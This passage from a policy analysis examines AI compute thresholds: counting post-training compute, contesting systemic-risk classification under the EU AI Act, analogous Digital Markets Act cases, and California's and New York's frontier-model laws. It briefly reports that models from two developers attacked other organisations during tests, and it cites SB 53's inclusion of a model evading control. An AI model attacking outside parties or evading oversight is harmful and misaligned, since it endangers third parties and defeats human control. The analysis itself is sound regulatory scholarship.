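Composer 2.5 is also relevant to a disagreement about which compute should count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission follows in its guidelines, also includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run.

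Heim and Koessler give three reasons for excluding post-training compute. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so they provide no evidence for a threshold based on pre-training and post-training compute combined. Post-training compute is also too small to make much difference. Finally, developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, so measuring and reporting every version would be burdensome. They would use capability tests to account for the gains from post-training.

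The claim that post-training uses little compute was reasonable in 2024. Fine-tuning was estimated to use around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and about 14% in the largest case identified, apart from a small robotics model that used about 200%. Leaving out even 14% would have caused a smaller error than the 30% the Commission allows. The effect on the threshold grows quickly as post-training uses more compute.

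| Post-training compute, relative to pre-training | Pre-training compute at which the total reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 14% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 567% (85% of the total) | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Recent models have reached the lower half of the table. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor had increased reinforcement learning twentyfold over the previous version while keeping the same pre-trained model. Under the EU's count, such a model could cross the threshold with less than 5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, but under Heim and Koessler's rule it would be well below the threshold.

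Cursor is not typical of the largest developers. It started from models that were already pre-trained, so it had good reason to spend its own compute on post-training. It is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which could reduce post-training's share of its compute. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures. But OpenAI also seems to have shifted toward post-training with GPT-5, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift among leading developers. The exact post-training shares at the largest laboratories remain uncertain, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin".

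Heim and Koessler's second reason therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Their point about scaling laws is stronger, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add less capability than one used for pre-training. A combined total treats the two as equal without good evidence. But counting only pre-training treats the later operations as adding nothing, which is harder to defend when a company uses most of its compute for them.

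The EU rules also make repeated measurement less burdensome than Heim and Koessler feared. A provider can keep one running total for all later versions of its own model, and other companies need to act only if they change the model significantly. This matters for a company like Cursor, which says it uses user feedback to release improved versions of Composer several times a day.

Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each task, all of the same length, and the company trains it on only the best one. For each token in the chosen attempt, generating all eight attempts takes about 16 operations per parameter, and training takes another six. Applying the formula 6 × P × D only to the tokens used in training would count just six of those 22 operations. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that the company should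 count all 22.

Hardware records would capture the discarded attempts, but the company must measure utilisation separately for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% for this stage, well below its range for pre-training. A company that applied its pre-training figure to the whole run could overstate the total by enough to place a model above the threshold when it is actually below.

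## Notifying and contesting under the EU AI Act

Once a company has estimated a model's training compute, Article 52 of the AI Act determines what it must tell the European Commission, when, and how it can contest the model's classification. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

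### The notification

The European Commission may require a provider to notify it as soon as the provider can foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, even if this is not certain. The two-week period for notifying can therefore start when a company settles its training plan, long before training reaches the threshold.

The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The Commission asks for evidence about the model's capabilities only if the provider wants to contest the classification.

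A provider takes a greater risk by not notifying the Commission than by notifying it and contesting the classification unsuccessfully. If the Commission discovers a model that it should have been notified about, it can designate the model as carrying systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, just as they would after a timely notification and an unsuccessful challenge.

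Some very large training runs fall outside this procedure because the presumption covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose are ones that can only transcribe speech, play chess or model weather patterns. A company could therefore use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a weather model without triggering the presumption.

### Two ways to contest

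A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or concede that the model has them but argue that it still poses no systemic risk.

The wording of Article 52 fits the second argument better than the first. In the European Commission's text, a provider may show that "although it meets that requirement", its model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The requirement is having high-impact capabilities, so on a literal reading the provider would have to accept that its model has them before it could object.

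The Commission avoids this result by relying on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. On this reading, a provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has also shown that the model poses no systemic risk. The reading is sensible, since evidence about capabilities could not otherwise rebut a presumption about capabilities, but it rests on guidelines that a court could reject.

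The second argument is much harder to win. Under the Act, a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A provider would have to explain why a model as capable as the best in the world poses no such risk.

The European Commission does not let a company take a model out of the class by arguing that safeguards make it safe, whether those safeguards are already in place or only planned. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and reduce. If a company could take its model out of the class by promising to install a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, it would no longer have a duty to keep the filter working. A company whose model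 stays in the class can still use the filter to help meet its duty to reduce systemic risks.

It is less clear what counts as a safeguard. A filter added to a finished model plainly counts, but a model might instead know little about viruses because its training data contained almost nothing on the subject. That lack of knowledge looks like one of the "specific characteristics" that Article 52 allows a provider to rely on, but it also looks like a safeguard if the provider removed the material deliberately to make the model safer. The Commission does not discuss this case, and it gives no example of a highly capable model that poses no systemic risk.

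### Evidence and decision

A provider that contests its model's capabilities should submit whatever it knows about them when it notifies, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- how the company selected and processed the data, and how it trains the model
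- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- the tools the company expects the model to use, and how much text it should be able to take in at once

These details help the Commission judge whether the benchmark scores are plausible. A low forecast would be suspicious, for example, if the company planned to use the same methods and as much data as a competitor with a much better model. The expected tools matter because a model that can search the web or run code may be far more capable than its score without those tools suggests.

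There is no official set of benchmarks for showing that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. *Article 51* requires these capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the European Commission had not yet specified them when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. It had earlier said in a Q&A that the AI Office, its department for supervising these models, would clarify the classification with help from a project at the Commission's research centre. Without an agreed list, a provider must choose its own tests and persuade the Commission that they are the right ones.

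When the European Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, it will consider benchmark scores, how well the model's training compute indicates its place among the most advanced models, and how far that compute exceeds the threshold. The presumption should therefore be easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that has the same forecast scores.

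If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material such as other companies' business secrets. The final decision must give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the Commission's guidance on contesting a classification sets a deadline for that decision.

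### What the provider owes in the meantime

The missing deadline matters because contesting a classification does not suspend the extra duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's FAQ, they include:

- evaluating the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
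- recording serious incidents and reporting them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
- protecting the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from theft and misuse

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. It can also use other methods if it convinces the Commission that they work.

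If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so a provider that ignored the duties while waiting for the decision would apparently have broken the law even if it was right about the model.

After a successful challenge, the provider still has the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If the model is released under a free and open-source licence, a successful challenge can remove other duties along with those for systemic risk. The Act exempts providers of such models from some documentation duties, and from appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU, but only if the model does not carry systemic risk.

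Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that important information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A company might win its challenge by forecasting weak capabilities, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at finding software flaws. The Commission could then reverse its decision or designate the model separately.

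The Act also leaves room for legal dispute about when the duties begin. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A provider could argue that this exception covers a model still in training, so no duties apply until release. The Commission instead treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pre-training run, and expects providers to assess and reduce risks from then on. The notification rule supports the Commission's reading, since early notice would serve little purpose if the Act did not apply to models in training.

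### Contesting before the model exists

Suppose that in late 2026 a European company plans to train the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, using 16,000 chips and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Competitors have built more capable models by then, and the company expects its own to be well behind the frontier. It finishes its compute estimate on 1 September and starts training a month later.

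| Date | Event | Best evidence of the model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company estimates the total at 3.8 × 10^25 | Test results from smaller models |
| 15 September | The deadline for notification, with any arguments | A forecast based on those results |
| 1 October | Pre-training begins | The same forecast |
| 19 October | The total passes 10^25 and the extra duties begin | Tests of a partly trained model |
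| 9 December | Pre-training ends | Tests of the complete pre-trained model |

The company must make its case twelve weeks before it can test the pre-trained model, and longer before it can test the version it will release. It would avoid the extra duties altogether only if the Commission accepted that case within about five weeks of the notification.

The company could make a forecast by training several small models in the same way, plotting their scores against their training compute and extending the curve. If the largest used 10^24 operations, the curve would have to extend to a model trained with 38 times as much compute. Such a curve is a poor way to rule out skills that appear suddenly at a larger scale, the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

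Article 52 gives the company no clear right to return in December with real results. It lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated the model on the basis of its capabilities or impact. Such a provider can apply six months after the decision, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new and detailed reasons. There is no matching provision for a model in the class because of its compute.

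The provider of a designated model has a clearer right to reassessment than the provider of a presumed model. This is strange, because the Commission examines a designated model individually before classifying it, but may know little more about a presumed model than its training compute.

The company has two less certain options. If the Commission is still considering the case in December and plans to reject the arguments, the company could include the new results in its response to the draft decision. The Commission could also reconsider a rejection voluntarily, since Article 52 does not forbid it. But the Commission does not promise to consider later tests. It asks for the information available "at the time of notification" and compares the model with the most advanced models at that time.

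Requiring companies to make their arguments early tells the Commission about possible disputes before training begins, and prevents companies from reopening a case whenever they find a benchmark on which their model does badly. Giving companies one more chance to contest after training would preserve most of these benefits and let them use test results to rebut the presumption based on compute, as a rebuttable presumption is meant to allow.

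### Is the model among the most advanced?

The company would mainly argue that the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 can be too weak to qualify in late 2026.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is nearly four times the legal threshold, which counts against the company under the Commission's approach. But if the leading models of late 2026 used at least ten times as much compute as this model, the same figure could help the company by suggesting that its model is unlikely to match them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

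The Commission could reply that Article 52 allows a model out of the class only "exceptionally", and that if dozens of providers can make the same argument, their models are not exceptional. On this view, an outdated threshold should be raised, and until it is, the Commission should not compensate by removing models from the class one at a time.

Benchmark averages could also hide a serious danger. A model might be far behind its competitors in coding and mathematics but nearly match them at helping someone grow a virus. The company would need to forecast the model's performance on dangerous tasks as well as general ones, and forecasts are least reliable for the dangerous tasks.

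Whether a model matches "the most advanced models" can depend on which models that phrase covers. Suppose, for illustration, that the three best models average 85% on a suitable set of tests and the twentieth-best scores 70%. The company forecasts that its own model will score 50% after pre-training, give or take 8 points. The other models' scores include gains from post-training, so the company has to add its own expected gains. If those are 15 points, its model should score about 65% and could reach 73%, which is above the twentieth-best model's score but well below the top three's average.

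Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how close to them another model must come. If the comparison is with the three best models, even the highest forecast is 12 points short, so the company has a strong case. If it is with the best twenty, the central forecast is still too low but the highest is not, and the Commission could reasonably say that the company had raised a doubt without "manifestly" calling the presumption into question.

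Suppose the company then tests the finished model and it scores 63%. This removes the uncertainty about post-training and puts the model clearly below both groups. If the model also does badly on dangerous tasks after a serious effort to draw out its abilities, the company should win on either comparison. The new results could therefore take the model out of the class even if the September evidence did not, provided the Commission agreed to consider them.

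The company seems to have the better reading of the law. "Exceptionally" describes how rare legislators expected these cases to be, and it would be odd if a model that didn't meet the definition had to stay in the class because the Commission had not updated the threshold. The decision is much closer on the evidence available in September. The consequences of a mistake somewhat favour the company, because a provider must notify the Commission again if better results contradict a forecast it accepted, while no rule requires anyone to correct the rejection of a good forecast. The duty to notify again is a safeguard only if the provider tests the model properly and reports what it finds.

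The moving frontier could also let older models escape classification. According to the European Commission, companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the provider of a 2024 model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP waited until that deadline to notify, the Commission would apparently compare it with the most advanced models of 2027. It might then not be classified, even though it was close to the frontier when it came out. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) advises providers to check which of their models the transitional period covers and to document their reasoning.

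### Practice so far

There appears to be no public record of a provider contesting the presumption, and the Commission does not seem to have published how many notifications it has received. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that providers rarely object, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on their arguments.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be available as of early December 2026. A list would give outsiders a rough way to detect successful challenges. If a model plainly used more than 10^25 operations but was not listed, the Commission might have accepted its provider's arguments, although the provider might also have failed to notify or still have time to comply.

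For the first year after the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission relied on cooperation. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing systemic risks. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers had hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming.

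Most of the relevant providers had also signed the Code of Practice. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that Meta had not signed. This may help explain the lack of public disputes. A company that has organised its work around the code gains less by leaving the class, and a company at the frontier cannot plausibly argue that its model is behind.

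Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model for its own evaluations and order a provider to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases.

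The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers whose models meet them received extra questions about Article 55.

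According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

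The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. All of these publicly reported inquiries concern how providers meet their duties rather than whether a particular model belongs in the class.

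Disputes of that kind could still take up a lot of the AI Office's time as more models cross the threshold. The office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. A lead scientific adviser supports its work on testing, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

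Several civil-society groups doubt that the EU can check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. A provider contesting the presumption relies on both kinds of claim. With access to the model, the Commission could repeat the provider's tests after training, but in September it would have only the forecast and the results from smaller models.

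## How the same standard of proof has worked under the Digital Markets Act

No public case yet shows how strong a provider's evidence must be under Article 52, but the EU has applied a very similar presumption to online platforms since 2023. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts what "gatekeepers", such as Google and Apple, can do with services that other businesses need to reach their customers. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover.

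### Two presumptions in nearly the same words

Under Article 3 of the DMA, a gatekeeper must meet three requirements. The law presumes each of them from a threshold.

| What the law presumes | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the service available in at least three member states |
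| The service is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| The company's position is entrenched and durable | That many users in each of the last three financial years |

A company above all three thresholds must notify the Commission within two months and can include arguments against its designation. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide.

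The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) both allow a company that meets the numerical thresholds to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the presumption is "exceptionally" wrong in its case. The DMA adds that the European Commission may reject arguments at once if they do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission seems to have modelled its reading of the AI Act on the DMA. Its AI Act guidelines appear to borrow the word "manifestly", and their sentence on the burden of proof closely follows recital 23 of the DMA.

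Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that under the DMA, the Commission can accept the arguments at once, reject them at once, or open a market investigation to examine them more closely.

### The services that escaped

The first companies notified the Commission in July 2023. Seven of their services met the thresholds, but the Commission did not designate them because it concluded that they were not important gateways.

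The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments against designating its browser and did not open an investigation. Gmail and Outlook.com were not designated either, according to *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024). An email service can have a huge number of users without being a gateway. A shop can write to a Gmail user from an account with any provider, so Google has less control over access to that user than the owner of a closed messaging app would have.

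The other four services were Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. The Commission began investigating them on 5 September 2023 and closed the investigations about five months later without designating any of the four, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services*.

Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the decision on Edge. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case on 2 September 2026. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* reports that the court cited a browser usage figure of 5.8%. A browser can therefore have tens of millions of users and still be too small compared with its competitors to count as a gateway.

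The public versions of the Commission's decisions omit confidential information, so it is hard to compare exactly how far each service exceeded the thresholds. But according to Wolters Kluwer, every service whose owner's arguments led to a market investigation escaped designation, so the difficult part for an owner is persuading the Commission to open one.

### Why ByteDance failed

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was the only gatekeeper with less than €7.5 billion in EU turnover, according to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, and it met the first threshold because its worldwide market value was above €75 billion. ByteDance argued that this value came mainly from its business in China and was weak evidence of its importance in Europe. The Commission dismissed the argument as irrelevant and designated the company a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023.

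On 17 July 2024, the General Court held that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the whole argument. A company may use low EU turnover, along with other evidence, to show that its presence in the EU is limited and that it is unlikely to earn much from its users there soon. But ByteDance offered no evidence that anything prevented it from using its Chinese wealth to strengthen its position in Europe, so it still lost on this point.

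ByteDance also argued that TikTok's users were not locked in, because many used other social networks too. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer later put the share at 70 to 80%. The General Court considered it normal for people to use several social networks, since many already had Facebook or Instagram accounts when TikTok launched and kept using them. The Commission had also found that people spent significantly more time on TikTok than on other networks.

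The argument that TikTok was a smaller challenger failed because of its growth. Business Day's *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label* (2024) quotes the judges as saying that TikTok had quickly reached half as many EU users as Facebook and Instagram, and that it had strengthened its position after competitors launched the short-video services Reels and Shorts. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that ByteDance's market value and user numbers were far above the thresholds and still rising.

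The court set a high standard of proof. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the numbers are misleading. The arguments don't have to be numerical, but they must relate directly to the thresholds. The Commission could therefore ignore ByteDance's more general arguments about the aims of the DMA. A company also cannot give the court rebuttal evidence it didn't first give the Commission.

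### The appeal and the Meta case

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At a hearing in May 2026, it argued that a company should need only initial evidence to obtain an investigation, in which it could make its full case. Wolters Kluwer finds this reasonable, because a company cannot know in advance how much evidence it will need.

Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal in his opinion of 15 October 2026. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi wants rebuttal arguments to be "genuinely compelling", with no easily identifiable weaknesses. But he concludes that when arguments meet this standard, the Commission cannot reject them without opening an investigation. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to *Setback for TikTok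 as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* in The Straits Times. Their judgment still appears to be pending.

The General Court applied the same standard to Meta in a judgment of 3 June 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026). Meta argued that Messenger carried little of the communication between businesses and consumers, and that people also used other chat services. The court found the first argument insufficiently substantiated and the second unsupported by specific data. Meta also pointed out that people mainly use Messenger to talk to each other, but the court replied that such a service can still be an important gateway for businesses.

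Meta did better with Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023, while the Commission was considering the case, Meta limited the number of listings each user could post, to discourage business use. The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, but the court annulled that part of the decision because the Commission had not properly explained why the change made no difference. The issue was whether the DMA covers this kind of service, which is separate from the right to rebut.

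An AI provider whose first test results arrive before the Commission decides could still cite the Marketplace ruling to argue that the Commission must at least explain why it is disregarding new facts. Biondi's opinion would count against the provider, because he concludes that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification.

### What an AI provider could learn

The evidence has to address the specific thing the law presumes. ByteDance could not show that TikTok was unimportant by showing that its users also had Instagram. Similarly, an AI provider could not show that its model was weak by showing that customers could get the same help from a competitor's model. Arguments that the extra duties would harm European innovation would probably fail, as ByteDance's arguments about the aims of the DMA did.

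A provider might instead argue, much as ByteDance did about its Chinese business, that its compute figure overstates the model's capabilities because its training method was inefficient. The General Court's reasoning suggests that the Commission should consider this argument, but the provider must also show that the inefficiency made the model weaker. Scores on tests also used for competitors' models would be much better evidence than a general statement that the model is behind the frontier. Meta's failure over Messenger shows the risk of leaving out specific data.

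The results also suggest that a company's position relative to its competitors can matter, not only its distance from the threshold. Edge passed the user threshold but had a small share of browser usage, whereas TikTok was far above the threshold and already half the size of the largest networks. Relative position should matter even more under the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under the DMA, a service must be an important gateway, and several services can meet that test at once.

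No court has to apply the DMA standard to the AI Act, and a provider would have a reasonable argument against doing so. The General Court inferred its high standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, but Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". Biondi kept the standard but described the General Court's use of "exceptionally" as "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice gives that word less weight, the standard will depend more on "manifestly".

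The standard is also new. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling, although the General Court used the same standard in Meta's case. He notes that in ordinary EU competition law, the authority must prove an infringement and companies can present new evidence in court.

The Commission could reply that Article 52 requires a provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, which is a demanding standard even without the word "manifestly". Because the two laws are similar, a court would probably at least start from the ByteDance judgment. Whether it should reach the same result depends on how similar the two laws are in practice.

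### Forecasts and the missing investigation

The two laws differ most in what the Commission can know when it decides, and in what it can do if it is unsure.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Past financial figures and user numbers | Training compute, which may still be an estimate |
| What the company must rebut | The importance of an existing service | The capabilities of a model that may not exist yet |
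| Time limit for the first decision | 45 working days | None |
| Serious but inconclusive arguments | Market investigation | No separate stage |
| Duties while the Commission decides | None, since they begin six months after designation | All the extra duties, once training passes 10^25 operations |

The DMA also involves some prediction. The General Court considered how much ByteDance might soon earn from its European users, as well as what it had already earned. But millions of people already used the service in dispute, whereas an AI provider may have to make its case using only evidence from smaller models.

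The company in the earlier example forecasts a score of 65% for its finished model, when the twentieth-best model scores 70%. Suppose the true score has a 95% chance of being within 8 points of the forecast, and errors follow a normal distribution. The model then has about an 89% chance of scoring below 70%, which sounds like a high degree of plausibility. But Biondi says a rebuttal must not have an easily identifiable weakness, and this forecast has one because it is based on models trained with at most one thirty-eighth of the compute. A strict application of his test could therefore rule out many honest forecasts, even well-made ones.

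Under the DMA, an investigation gives the Commission time to resolve some of this uncertainty. The company still has the burden of proof, but the Commission does not have to clear or designate it immediately. The Commission designated none of the four services it investigated in 2023, so designating them without an investigation would have been wrong in all four cases.

The AI Act has no equivalent stage. The guidelines do not add one to Article 52, and the Commission's general enforcement powers are not part of the Act's process for deciding a rebuttal.

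Under the DMA, arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question can lead to an investigation, which the company might still lose. But under the AI Act guidelines, the same showing would appear to free the model from the extra duties immediately. The Commission may therefore be reluctant to accept that a forecast meets the standard, even if it would be willing to investigate a platform on equally strong evidence.

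An investigation is easier to justify for an AI model than for a platform. A platform has no gatekeeper duties while the Commission investigates, so a long investigation delays protection for its users and competitors. An AI provider has to keep meeting the extra duties, so the Commission could wait for better evidence without leaving the model unregulated. Since Article 52 sets no deadline, the Commission could leave a serious case open until training ends, ask for the results and then decide. The delay would burden the provider, but the decision would be based on the model it had built.

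## Compute triggers without rebuttal in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois avoid the problem of judging a model from a forecast because their laws contain no classification for a developer to contest. All three use a bright-line definition set at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

### California's three definitions

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the much stricter SB 1047. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, three definitions determine which companies have duties and how heavy those duties are.

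A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Both count toward the total, so a company can't lower it by switching from one to the other.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. A company that starts a run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, even though the running total on the 16,000 chips in the earlier examples would not pass 10^26 for another six months.

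A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI. A carmaker with $20 billion in sales would therefore qualify as soon as it started its first training run above the compute threshold. A startup that had raised $5 billion from investors but had very little revenue would not, although a trigger based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could cover it.

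Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also assess and manage that risk, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

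None of these definitions depends on what a model can do, so no test result can exempt a model or its developer from the law. A large developer can move down a tier if its revenue falls, but not if its model does badly on a test.

The definitions leave at least one case unclear. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The law counts the original run together with the later training, so the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used", and this company has used only a fifth of the threshold. On a literal reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have the duties. The Attorney General could argue that the original run also counts toward the developer's total.

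### Where capability comes in

Capability matters only for large frontier developers, and each of them decides how to measure it. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which has to describe how the developer:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses its models against them
- applies safeguards based on the results
- reviews the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
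- uses outside experts to assess the risks and the safeguards

When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

Under SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, a model must be likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law requires both the scale of harm and one of these three kinds of behaviour, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. A model that stole $10 million on its own would not meet the definition because the loss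 would be too small.

The law sets no minimum standard for the developer's thresholds. One company might require safeguards once novices using its model can complete 40% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, while another might wait until they can complete 80%. If both models score 60%, only the first company must add safeguards, though both companies may be obeying the law.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore raise a threshold after a bad result, but only openly. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, a cautious legal department might prefer to keep its promises vague.

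### What California can check

California can easily see whether a company it knows to be covered has published a framework and a transparency report. Its Office of Emergency Services also receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. Developers must submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The state is much less able to check whether the documents are accurate. SB 53 does not require a company to tell anyone that it has started a training run, or to state the training compute in its transparency report. If a company believes that it used 9 × 10^25 operations and is exempt, the state has no figure to check. A bright line therefore gives more certainty to the company, which knows its own total, than to the state.

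The law also gives no agency the power to test a model or demand the full results of the developer's tests. Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish if they describe the kind of material removed, give their reasons and keep the originals for five years. The Attorney General could presumably seek the originals in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue.

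Employees are the most likely source of such a reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the law or created a serious danger. But a company that ran a respectable test and missed a dangerous ability may not have broken the law, because the ban on misleading statements does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

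### New York's RAISE Act

New York lawmakers passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Governor signed it on 19 December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers agreed to amend the act in a deal with the Governor, who signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced nearly all of the act, so descriptions of the 2025 version are now mostly out of date.

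The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

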